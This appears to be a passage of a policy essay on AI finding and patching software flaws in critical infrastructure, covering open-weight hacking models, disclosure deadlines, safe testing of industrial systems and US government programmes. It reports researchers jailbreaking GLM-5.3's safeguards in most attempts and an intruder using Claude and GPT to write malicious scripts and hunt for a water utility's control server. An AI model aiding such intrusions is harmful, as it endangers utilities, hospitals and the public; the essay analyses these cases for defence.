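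The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, so these models matter more. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two of them on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated multi-step attacks. The better one, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June and performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, independently concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

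AISI cautioned that this result didn't predict whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced the next version, GLM-5.3, on August 14, and it scored 84.5% on the CyberGym test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to give selected security partners access first. Anthropic had taken a similar approach, but for much longer.

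On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they also cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. They got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of attempts. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

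GLM-5.3 was weaker at long attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, but still behind the leading closed ones. AISI had found that GLM-5.2 was also further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. So attackers with an open model could probably match Mythos Preview at building single exploits by the end of August, but not yet at using them to take over a whole network.

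The restriction gave defenders just under five months, from April 7 to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. That was enough for Mozilla, but hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply a critical update, according to IFP. Even a patch that was ready on the first day would typically have reached hospital equipment about a year too late. The restriction also kept the model from defenders who weren't partners.

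More than a month after the release, nobody had publicly linked GLM-5.3 to a serious attack. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. His point is a reasonable response to predictions of immediate disaster. But attacks using the model could have gone unrecognized, because people who run it on their own computers leave no record with Z.ai, and investigators can rarely tell which model an intruder used.

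A commentary in Lawfare argues that governments can't keep such models away from criminals, and should prepare for a time when anyone can run one on a desktop computer. It recommends putting less effort into export bans and mandatory guardrails, and more into tightening security in government and business. The record of Mythos Preview supports the prediction, but the restriction was not pointless, because five months are valuable to anyone who can use them.

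### Should the search continue?

A flaw that only Anthropic and a maintainer know about is hardly more dangerous than it was before Claude found it. The danger grows when the details get out before the fix is released. The dashboard can therefore be read as evidence that discovery has outrun repair, but not necessarily that further searching adds risk.

Disclosure programmes are meant to stop attackers, but their deadlines can expose flaws before they are fixed. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 maintainers will have 30 days to fix a flaw of high or critical severity and 45 days to fix any other, down from 90. Some serious flaws had already passed the 90-day deadline unpublished, and Anthropic will publish its reports on them after giving their maintainers 30 more days. If a maintainer still has no patch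 by then, attackers will get a description of a flaw they can still exploit.

Disclosure deadlines exist because vendors used to ignore reports. They put pressure on a company that could hire more engineers, but they don't give a volunteer project more people to do the work. When Project Zero consulted vendors about its deadlines, some worried that engineers would fix the flaws with the nearest deadlines before more serious ones, and that a company with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying. Both problems seem at least as likely in a project that two people maintain in their spare time.

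The opposite reading is that attackers will find these flaws anyway, so somebody should pay to fix the backlog. Anthropic gives this as its reason for the shorter deadlines. It says that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. GLM-5.3 makes this more plausible, since criminals can now run a comparable search.

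There is less evidence that criminals are doing so. An attacker needs only one good way into a network, and many can already get in through old flaws that the owner never patched. The forecast that attackers will eventually find most of the backlog is reasonable for serious flaws in popular software, but much weaker for the thousands of minor ones.

The case for paying for repair holds whether or not attackers are finding the same flaws. Faster patching gives attackers less time to use any flaws they have found, and it gets patches out for the others before those flaws are published at a disclosure deadline. More searching is harder to justify in a project with a long backlog, because a new report joins the queue unless it is serious enough to go to the front. Searching makes much more sense for an owner like Mozilla, which can fix the flaws it finds and deliver the fixes.

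Most of the money has gone to finding flaws. At the launch, Anthropic offered up to $25 worth of model use for every dollar it donated to open-source groups. In August it announced a $35 million fund aimed more directly at fixing flaws, according to TNW (2026). Grants will go to patching widely used projects, automating that work, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. But these grants also come as AI credits. Credits can pay for draft patches and tests, but the shortage is of people who know the code well enough to approve them.

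Sending maintainers fewer reports would help them, but it would also leave them unaware of flaws that someone else already knows about. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity that it had not yet reported. Until a flaw is reported, its maintainer can't fix it, warn users or switch off the affected feature. A better compromise would be to report serious flaws immediately and hold back minor ones until the project has caught up.

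Anthropic's new policy makes an exception for software that is hard to deploy, such as critical infrastructure. In those cases, Anthropic will agree on a disclosure timeline with the vendor. This avoids publishing a flaw in a pump controller before operators can install the patch, but it does not protect them if an attacker with a similar model finds the flaw in the meantime.

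## Power, water and hospitals: testing and patching live systems

Operators of power plants, waterworks and hospitals often have good reasons to delay patches. Their operational technology controls physical processes, so a bad patch or a careless test can cut off a town's water or interrupt a patient's scan.

The equipment is often old. Companies replace office computers every few years, but the controller that runs a pump or a valve can stay in service for decades. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes processors generations behind the state of the art, on slow networks that ordinary security tools can overwhelm. Because each device does only one job, sloppy programming can go unnoticed for years, until a scanner sends a message the programmers never planned for.

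Restarting a controller can stop whatever it controls, whereas an office worker loses only a few minutes when a computer restarts. Suppliers also tend to certify their control software for specific versions of the operating system and other programs. An owner who installs a patch before the supplier approves it may lose technical support and have to repeat safety tests.

Many industrial devices carry out any correctly formatted command without checking who sent it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that a group with suspected links to Iran has been attacking controllers in American water, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. The group doesn't need an exploit because it uses the manufacturers' own configuration software. Even if an AI found and fixed every programming error in one of these controllers,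 the group could still attack it this way until the owner took it off the public internet or put it behind equipment that checks who is connecting.

### Accidents from well-meant work

A ping sweep sends a short message to every address on a network to see which machines answer. Administrators routinely run them on office networks. Duggan describes one on an industrial network. While it was running, a nine-foot robot arm whose controller was on standby swung 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of reach. In a chip factory, a sweep meant only to list the machines on the network froze a control system, destroying $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

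In Duggan's third case, a gas utility hired consultants to test its office network but had not agreed to a test of its control system. The consultants strayed into a part of the office network that was directly connected to the control system. The control system locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

Duggan doesn't name the companies or give dates, and we can't infer from three anecdotes how often scans cause accidents. Most scans probably cause none. But the anecdotes show that probing a system without breaking into it can move machinery or stop a gas supply.

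Updates have caused larger accidents. On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically from full power and stayed down for 48 hours. Krebs (2008), in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, reported that an engineer had installed a software update on a computer on the plant's business network that monitored chemical and diagnostic data. Garabito, in *Software Update Shuts Down Nuclear Power Plant*, quotes the newspaper's explanation that the update synchronised the computer's data with a control system, so restarting the computer also reset the data on the control system. Safety systems then misinterpreted the missing data as a drop in cooling water.

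The plant's own report from that afternoon, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), describes a real drop in the reactor's water level. The reactor lost its supply of feedwater, and the level fell until emergency pumps started and restored it. At its lowest, the water was still about 90 inches above the fuel. The plant had not yet found the cause at the time. The two accounts are compatible if the missing data made the controls cut off the feedwater, but then the safety systems were responding to a real shortage, not a misreading. Either way, testing the updated computer by itself would not have revealed the problem, which came from its connection to another machine.

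The biggest accident came from a security product, CrowdStrike's Falcon, which detects attacks. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent computers running Falcon a faulty update, which caused a memory error that crashed Windows. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March and withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million devices had crashed, nearly 1% of all Microsoft systems, according to Nadeau's *Recent CrowdStrike outage*.

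Nobody could repair the crashed computers over the internet, so someone had to go to each one. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) draws on scans of American hospitals' internet-facing services that the team was already running to detect ransomware attacks. The team had data on 2,232 hospitals and saw disruptions at 759 (34%). Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitoring, medical imaging and access to health records. Most hospitals' services returned within six hours, but some were out for more than two days.

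The study can't prove that the update caused every outage, and it did not measure harm to patients. Still, one of its two scanning methods detected 128 outages on the day of the update, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks. CrowdStrike's customers had chosen its software, and the company's engineers knew the product far better than an outside AI would know a hospital's equipment.

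### What AI can do to industrial systems

AI now finds flaws in industrial software much faster than people do. In November 2026 the security company Forescout announced that an AI system had helped its researchers find 99 vulnerabilities in 90 hours (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*). They searched ten TCP/IP stacks, the programs that let devices communicate over a network. Many manufacturers can build the same stack into their products, so a single flaw may affect both pumps and patient monitors. The researchers estimated that the work would have taken nine months without AI, or about 16 times as long at 160 working hours a month, but nobody did the work by hand to check.

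A month earlier, an AI research system called Cipher had taken three hours and 49 minutes to find four flaws in EPICS, control software that physics laboratories use to run particle beams. The flaws were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old. *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who explains that laboratories freeze their installations for years because rebuilding a control system means stopping experiments. A corrected version of EPICS exists, but it only helps laboratories that can find time to install it.

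Exploiting a flaw in a controller is harder than finding one. In a test published around the start of September, Forescout asked Anthropic's Claude to adapt a working exploit for one industrial controller to a similar one. Water utilities use controllers like these (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*). Claude succeeded, but the last stage alone took eight and a half hours and cost $535.74 in model use. Claude followed many false leads, and a researcher had to keep steering it back. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without Claude.

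The researchers then asked Claude to build a more capable program on top of the exploit. One of its attempts wrote to the wrong part of the controller's memory and destroyed the device.

Attackers can probably do more now than the successful exploit showed, because the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The destroyed controller matters more for anyone who wants to use AI to harden a plant. Claude was following instructions on equipment that its users owned. Forescout thinks the more immediate danger is "an authorized agent taking the wrong action on a physical system", rather than an agent deciding by itself to attack one.

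Planning an attack is another skill, and models differ widely in it. Three models usually succeeded in the Frenos tests, but Sabin reports that three others the researchers also considered frontier models scored only 17.9% to 31.9%, less than the best foreign open-weight model. The best American open-weight model scored 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't work out why supposedly comparable ones scored so differently. The company also used a fairly simple setup, and one of its founders thinks better tools could have raised the scores.

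A model that can plan an attack may still fail to carry it out. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study from the UK's AISI, tested models on two simulated attacks. In the best run, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps of an attack on a company's office network. In the seven-step attack on an industrial system, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than three. These models date from February 2026 or earlier, and each generation did better than the last on the office network, so current models can probably get further.

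### The intrusion at Monterrey

In January 2026 an unknown intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. The utility was one of several Mexican government organisations the intruder attacked that winter with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Gambit Security recovered the intruder's files, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

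The intruder had shown no interest in industrial systems. But within hours of getting access to the office network, Claude found a server linking that network to the systems that monitor and control the utility's equipment. Without being told what the server was for, Claude identified it as a possible route to critical infrastructure, read the supplier's documentation and tried long lists of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder ever reached the control systems.

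Dragos concludes that AI made industrial equipment visible to an intruder who would not have looked for it, but provided no new way to attack it. That visibility weakens a protection many utilities have relied on, perhaps unintentionally. Industrial systems are obscure, and most criminals who got into a water company's office network did not understand what they had found.

Dragos, which sells monitoring for control networks, also argues that utilities need such monitoring because they can rely less and less on prevention alone. In this case an ordinary preventive measure, a password the intruder could not guess, was apparently enough. But a monitoring system should also detect a burst of failed logins, and a utility that noticed them could have removed the intruder before the next attempt.

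Attackers still need to know how to cause damage once they are inside. According to Help Net Security, the antivirus company Kaspersky worries that industrial firms are giving this knowledge away by asking public AI models for help with their control systems. A programme that used AI to harden plants would have a similar problem, because it would produce detailed descriptions of how to attack each plant and would have to protect those descriptions well.

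### Testing without touching the plant

Duggan recommends replacing each usual step of a security test with one that sends no traffic to working equipment. The safer methods take more effort, and each can miss something.

| What the tester needs to know | Usual method in an office | Safer method | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machines are on the network | Send a message to every address | Read the records of switches and routers, trace the cables, or listen to existing traffic | Listening misses machines that rarely communicate |
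| Which services each machine runs | Try its network ports one by one | Check on the machine itself, or scan a duplicate | Differences between the duplicate and the original |
| Which flaws those services have | Run a vulnerability scanner | Look up the version in a public catalogue, or scan a duplicate | The catalogue lists only flaws that somebody has reported |

AI is well suited to reading a copy of a device's firmware, which needs no contact with the plant. A mistake at this stage only wastes time. But Claude made plenty of mistakes when it read the firmware for Forescout's test, including one analysis that led to an exploit that didn't work. Researchers therefore need a physical device to confirm what the AI finds, and it should be a spare because they may destroy it.

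Some laboratories have much more than a spare controller. PNNL's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource* describes test benches that CISA and companies use for research and training, with real control equipment and small working versions of physical processes. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems Cyber Range* (2026) describes a facility that combines full-scale grid hardware with simulation, so energy companies can test security products without touching live systems. For a 2026 exercise at NATO's cyber defence centre, the SANS Institute built an environment with nearly 70 real control devices and 100 virtual machines.

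These facilities can show how a type of controller responds to a scan or a patch. They are less useful for predicting what will happen at a particular plant, where engineers have been adding equipment and connections for 30 years. A test bench would have revealed the Hatch problem only if somebody had thought to copy the link between the business computer and the control system.

Separating the control system from other networks reduces the need for both testing and patching. Duggan considers complete separation the best protection but often impractical, because managers need data from the plant almost immediately. One compromise is a link that carries data out but nothing back in. Such a link would probably have prevented the shutdown at Hatch, if the newspaper's explanation is right. But separation also makes patching harder, since a technician may have to carry each patch to the machine.

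The last safeguard is to run the process by hand. Duggan says that where this is possible, people who know how to do it must be present during any security test. At Hatch, the flow from an emergency cooling system became unsteady, and operators steadied it by taking manual control. Working by hand is harder for hospitals. Tully and colleagues cite research showing that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without computers, and that medical errors become more likely when they have to do so.

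### An automated patching programme for hospitals

ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the AI Cyber Challenge, is trying to combine several of these substitutes. Its UPGRADE programme aims to find and fix flaws in hospital equipment automatically, in days instead of months. The software would search a digital model of a hospital for weaknesses. When it found one, it would obtain or write a patch, test it in the model, then install it with as little interruption as possible, according to ARPA-H.

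ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* names ten teams that will share up to $43 million if they meet their milestones. Northeastern University is building detailed digital copies of the devices across a whole hospital, so that staff can see what a patch would affect. Trail of Bits, a security company, plans to have AI create and check several fixes for each flaw. Siemens Healthineers, which makes medical scanners, is working on a way for hospitals with few resources to plan and install upgrades in bulk.

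Most patching tools don't account for how a patch affects patients. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* (2026) describes a system that will simulate how staff use each device and show them an estimate of how patching it would affect care. A hospital could use this estimate to decide whether to patch its infusion pumps tonight or wait until the ward is quieter.

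UPGRADE has published little about its progress. Galois, a company that leads one of the ten teams, reports that all the teams met for a hackathon, where they connected their tools and worked on problems based on real hospitals. No team seems to have published how many devices it has patched in a working hospital or how often its patches failed.

UPGRADE's success depends heavily on how closely its models match real hospitals. Andrew Carney, who manages the programme, said in Industrial Cyber's *HHS’ ARPA-H launches UPGRADE program to enhance hospital cyber resilience* that modelling all the complexities of a hospital's software is particularly challenging. If a model leaves out an old connection between a monitor and a records system, tests on it won't catch a patch that breaks that connection. Hospitals will also need manufacturers to accept patches written by somebody else's AI. ARPA-H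 expects to bring manufacturers into the programme, but getting their cooperation may be harder than building the technology.

### Deciding what to test live

The systems that most need hardening tend to tolerate testing least. An old controller with fragile network software is easy to attack and easy to break by accident during a test, while a modern one that could survive aggressive testing probably needs it less.

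There is a reasonable argument for testing fragile systems anyway. If a ping sweep can freeze a controller, an intruder or a new employee will eventually freeze it without warning, whereas the owner can schedule a test during a planned shutdown, with operators standing by. Thacker's Operation Floodlight would forbid disruptive tests, which makes sense for outside researchers, but an owner who has already stopped the process risks much less. Where the process can't stop and nobody can run it by hand, the owner should leave the live system alone and work on a duplicate.

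Testing is also less dangerous in some parts of a utility than in others. At Monterrey, the intruder started in the office network and tried to get through a server at its edge. An AI working for the utility could look for the same route by reading network records, and could test the office computers fairly safely. It would need a physical barrier to keep it there, because the gas utility's consultants also meant to test only an office network but went beyond it.

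Owners can limit the damage from bad patches by installing them in stages. Suppose a utility has 50 identical pump stations, and about one in 190 of its patches goes wrong, the same rate as OpenAI's. If the utility patches every station at once, a bad patch could stop all 50. If it patches one station first and waits a week, the same patch stops only that one, provided that the fault appears within the week. The other 49 remain vulnerable for an extra week, but for most flaws that adds little to a delay that already lasts months.

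Waiting for human approval is harder to defend during an attack. Forescout argues that defenders who require it for every action may not keep up with AI that attacks many devices at once. It advises owners to decide in advance which actions an AI may take alone, within what limits, and how to reverse them. Disconnecting a controller from the office network would often be a suitable action for an AI to take alone, since the pump can usually keep running and a technician can restore the connection. Rewriting the controller's software would not be suitable, as Forescout's own test showed.

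Some engineers want to avoid the cycle of testing and patching altogether. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* proposes using AI to prove mathematically that critical software does what its designers specified, which would rule out whole classes of flaws before anyone installs it. AI has become very good at proofs, so this is more realistic than it was a few years ago. But Galois sells this kind of work, so it stands to gain from the proposal. A proof also doesn't catch mistakes in the specification. If the specification lets a controller obey commands from anyone, software proven to match it will still be open to attack. Utilities would also have to install the new software on old equipment or replace the equipment.

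A small town is unlikely to own a duplicate of its control system or employ anyone who could test one. The safest course for the utility with the flawed message library would be for the vendor to test the patch on a bench with the same model of controller. The town's technician could then install it at one pump station, on a day when the tanks are full and somebody is there to work the pump by hand.

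## Plans to turn AI on infrastructure first, 2025 to 2026

A small town that can't test its own control system will need outside help, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers and the US government proposed several plans to provide it. Members of Congress have also proposed a more aggressive step, letting companies break into their attackers' computers. The table lists the plans from least to most intrusive.

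| Plan | Proposed by | Cost | What it involves | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Patchlight | Miles Brundage, 2025 | $2.4 billion over three years | AI repairs open-source code and helps owners install patches | Maintainers and owners agree |
| Gold Eagle | The White House, 2026 | Existing agency budgets | Agencies collect reports of flaws and send out advice on repairs | Companies choose whether to take part |
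| Project Lifeline 250 | The White House and the US health department, 2026 | Free to hospitals | Technology companies help rural hospitals | Hospitals sign up |
| Operation Floodlight | Joseph Thacker, 2026 | Perhaps $25 million to $500 million for a pilot | Outsiders test infrastructure for a bounty | A government safe harbour replaces the owner's consent |
| Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act | Representative Tom Graves, 2017 and 2019 | Paid by the companies | Victims enter their attackers' computers | A statute |

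### Patchlight

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote Operation Patchlight for the think tank IFP. It proposes spending $1.4 billion to secure open-source code, starting with $100 million in 2025 and reaching $1 billion in 2027. Nonprofits would use AI to search for flaws in the libraries that infrastructure depends on most, and would pay people to check the flaws and patches by hand.

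Another $1 billion would go to companies and non-profits that build AI tools for the people who run infrastructure. Brundage also wants AI companies to give maintainers early access to each new model, and to provide at least $1 billion worth of free or cheap model use a year for five years. In return, the government could approve the companies' data centre sites faster.

The tools for operators are the more original part. Often a lone administrator defends a hospital or power plant. Brundage imagines an assistant that helps this administrator install new patches, suggests changes where a patch conflicts with other software, and writes the documentation. He warned in August 2025 that finding more flaws without such help could just lengthen the backlog, as happened to open-source maintainers in 2026.

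The assistant would probably do more for a hospital's office computers than for its scanners, because suppliers may withdraw support for equipment that the owner has changed.

Brundage's budget rises tenfold in two years, whereas the field's main existing fund, Alpha-Omega, had received only millions. A budget that large would expand the search for vulnerabilities much faster than the number of maintainers who can approve the patches. AI companies have since voluntarily provided some of the free model use through programmes such as Glasswing.

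### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order, which resembles Patchlight, tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest AI models where appropriate. It provides no new money, compared with Patchlight's $2.4 billion, but asks the White House budget office to check whether existing grant programmes have funds available.

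The order also invites AI companies to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners together with the government. It rules out using this arrangement as a licensing system for new models.

Its main contribution to hardening is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in mid-July. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

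A company, agency or open-source group that finds a flaw can report it to Gold Eagle. Software checks the report and looks for duplicates. If the flaw needs coordinated disclosure, the report opens a case in VINCE, the system CISA already used for this purpose, as Jamison explained in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE, and the center's analysts work with the software's maker. Gold Eagle is meant to advise government and private defenders on which flaws to fix first and how, and to stop its members from scanning the same software twice.

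Nobody outside the government has to submit anything or act on the results. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to install patches, as it did in directive BOD 26-04, but it can only encourage everyone else to follow the directive.

The White House (2026) announced that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse was already taking in reports of flaws and would handle them "at a speed and scale never seen before". The announcement gives no figures for flaws received, patches written or machines repaired. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the clearinghouse's value was still unclear, and the government doesn't appear to have published any results since.

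Experts disagreed about whether Gold Eagle was needed. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing the job well. He added that Congress had given the government's share of the job to CISA, which the administration had since severely weakened. He would rather rehire CISA's staff than build something new at the Treasury.

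Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, was more hopeful. She thinks a clearinghouse could be valuable if it checks reports, merges duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. But she told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for a human to look at them, and the government would have a backlog as well as the maintainers.

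She also pointed out that Gold Eagle can coordinate only its own members, while other researchers will keep reporting directly to maintainers. Partial membership can still help a lot, though. Suppose ten companies scan the same library and each reports the same 20 flaws. The two volunteers who maintain it would get 200 reports. If eight of the companies used the clearinghouse, it could merge their 160 reports into 20, and the volunteers would get 60 in all.

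This assumes that the eight companies use the same clearinghouse, which is less likely now that there are several. By the summer of 2026 the Linux Foundation had created Akrites to coordinate disclosure, the software security company Chainguard had created Athena to organise findings, and IBM and Red Hat had launched Lightwell, which sells fixes. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris argues that another organisation doing parts of all three jobs won't necessarily reduce duplication. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, hopes the groups can agree on whom to tell and in what order. All these critics have a commercial interest in the answer. Moussouris' company, for example, sells advice on handling vulnerabilities.

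Too few reports could be as much of a problem as too many. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank which reports its flaws to Gold Eagle may expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The worry is natural because the Treasury runs the clearinghouse and one of its bureaus supervises national banks. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former government security chief, also questioned whether companies would share what they find. The government could resolve much of this concern by promising in writing not to use the reports against the companies that send them.

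Gold Eagle's advice seems more promising than its scanning. Lorenc thinks that telling people about a flaw and how to respond is an important job for a government, which often knows what industries foreign hackers and criminals are targeting. The advice could include workarounds for control systems that nobody can patch. Moussouris cautions that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency may each need to patch in a different order, so no central list will suit all of them.

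### One place to steal unfixed flaws

A clearinghouse has to hold details of unfixed flaws. Moussouris asked why a hacker would attack more than a thousand software projects "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place".

How much an attacker could steal from the clearinghouse depends on how quickly people fix the flaws. If 20 serious flaws arrive each day and each takes 90 days to fix, the store holds about 1,800 at any moment. If each takes 14 days, it holds 280. The clearinghouse could reduce what it stores further by deleting the technical details once the maintainer has them, although duplicates would then be harder to recognise.

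The agencies involved have had trouble protecting their own secrets. Moussouris mentions that CISA's passwords for Amazon's cloud service sat in a public code repository for six months. In November 2026 the Treasury's financial crimes bureau took systems offline after a hack and did not disclose what the attackers might have seen, according to *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Even if the hack was unrelated to Gold Eagle, a company would reasonably consider it when deciding whether to report its worst flaws to the Treasury. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reports that the White House was meanwhile reorganising its cyber staff after a change of leadership.

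The government could also exploit the reported flaws itself. The order requires the Treasury to consult the National Security Agency, which exploits vulnerabilities for spying, about setting up the clearinghouse. The order does not prohibit the government from using a flaw before the software's maker has fixed it. American officials may have no plan to do so, but a foreign software company would want more than a verbal assurance.

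China's system gives some idea of the risk. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. A 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares its reports with organisations connected to Chinese intelligence. Microsoft has suggested that the rule probably contributed to Chinese hackers' increased use of zero-days, though it couldn't trace particular attacks to particular reports.

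Since September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. Unlike Gold Eagle, this requirement is compulsory, but it excludes the far larger number of flaws that nobody has exploited. Dozens of security experts still objected in 2023, while the law was under negotiation, that it would give many government agencies access to a live list of unpatched vulnerabilities.

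### Free help for rural hospitals

Advice from a clearinghouse does little for a hospital that has nobody to act on it. Project Lifeline 250, a six-month pilot that began in South Carolina in October 2026, connects the state's rural hospitals with technology companies that provide free services, as Starks reported in *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (2026). The White House's cyber office and the health department run the pilot, and hospitals can also get free hardware, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Cybersecurity for Rural Healthcare Facilities* (2026).

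DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* that the pilot copies one for water utilities in Texas. Officials will also use the pilot to evaluate tools they might offer nationwide, according to Muoio (2026) in *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program*.

In an earlier offer, in June 2024, Microsoft and Google promised rural hospitals discounts and free security help. By September fewer than a quarter of the hospitals were using it, according to Nextgov's *Under a quarter of rural hospitals are using White House’s free cyber* (2024). Three months is a short time for a hospital to adopt a new product, and more may have joined later. But even when a product is free, hospitals need staff to install it, respond to its alerts and keep it updated. If South Carolina's pilot provides people as well as products,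 it will be a better test of what small hospitals need.

### Floodlight and the uninvited tester

The plans so far leave out owners who never ask for help. Thacker, a security researcher, liked Patchlight but thought it "should be more offensive in nature". In July 2026 he proposed Operation Floodlight, in which the government would pay people who find serious flaws in critical infrastructure, even if the owner had not invited them to look.

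A researcher who found a flaw would stop as soon as there was enough evidence and report it to a central team, probably at CISA or a partner. The team would confirm the flaw, work out who owned the system, contact the owner and pay the researcher. Thacker suggests starting with health care, water and emergency services. The rules would forbid researchers from disrupting operational technology, damaging anything, staying inside a system, taking more data than they need as proof, or running any test that might affect patients, power or water.

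Thacker expects the safe harbour to be the hard part, and he is right, because the president can't create a complete one alone. Prosecutors can promise not to charge researchers, but a system's owner could still sue. Executive Order 14409 also directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order is aimed at criminals, but a Floodlight tester who uses an AI agent to test a water company's website would want more protection than a prosecutor's promise.

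Congress could provide it by amending the federal hacking law and overriding the state ones. Since 2023, a similar Belgian law has protected, but not paid, people who look for flaws in an organisation's systems without its consent, as long as they do no more than necessary and promptly report what they find to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre.

Paying hackers could also create a legal problem in the United States. If the government recruits and pays a hacker to enter private networks, a court might treat the hacker as a government agent. The constitutional limits on government searches could then apply, and Floodlight includes no judicial approval. The precedent Thacker cites, a Defense Department programme that takes reports about contractors' systems, avoids this problem because the contractors volunteer.

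The safe harbour would also need to cover accidents. A careful tester may not know that a public web page connects to an old controller, and the ping sweeps that moved a robot arm and froze a chip factory were gentler than most security tests. Thacker doesn't say who would pay for the damage. His rules also don't limit how much an AI agent may do without supervision, although he expects AI to do more and more of the searching.

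He would pay $1,000 to $2,000 for a high-severity flaw and $2,000 to $5,000 for a critical one, and says more would be better. If a specialist in control systems charges $200 an hour, $5,000 covers 25 hours. Specialists would earn nothing for searches that find no flaw or for flaws that someone else reports first, so few would do this for a living.

The payments are more attractive to someone who can spend a few hours searching with an AI model. Otto, who had no experience, found a valid flaw in a website add-on in six hours. Thacker's rules mostly limit testers to that sort of target, such as login pages and records portals that anyone can reach over the internet. The money may therefore be enough for the work he would allow, but it won't buy an examination of the controllers behind those pages.

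The rules also conflict with the conditions for payment. Thacker wants to pay only for reproducible flaws with real impact, and his examples include getting past the login on a hospital's device control system. A researcher who obeys the rules can't safely prove such a flaw on a working system. The central team could try to reproduce it on a duplicate, but would need a large collection of old equipment. Without that collection, the less important flaws would be the easiest for Floodlight to pay for.

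The pilot would also be small compared with the problem. If half of its $25 million went to bounties averaging $2,500, it would pay for 5,000 flaws. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, in addition to its hospitals and emergency services.

Grants for repairs should probably be the core of the programme, though Thacker describes them as optional. A town that learns of a critical flaw but can't afford to fix it is slightly worse off than before, because the researcher and the central team now know about the flaw too. With a grant, the town could replace the software or at least take it off the internet.

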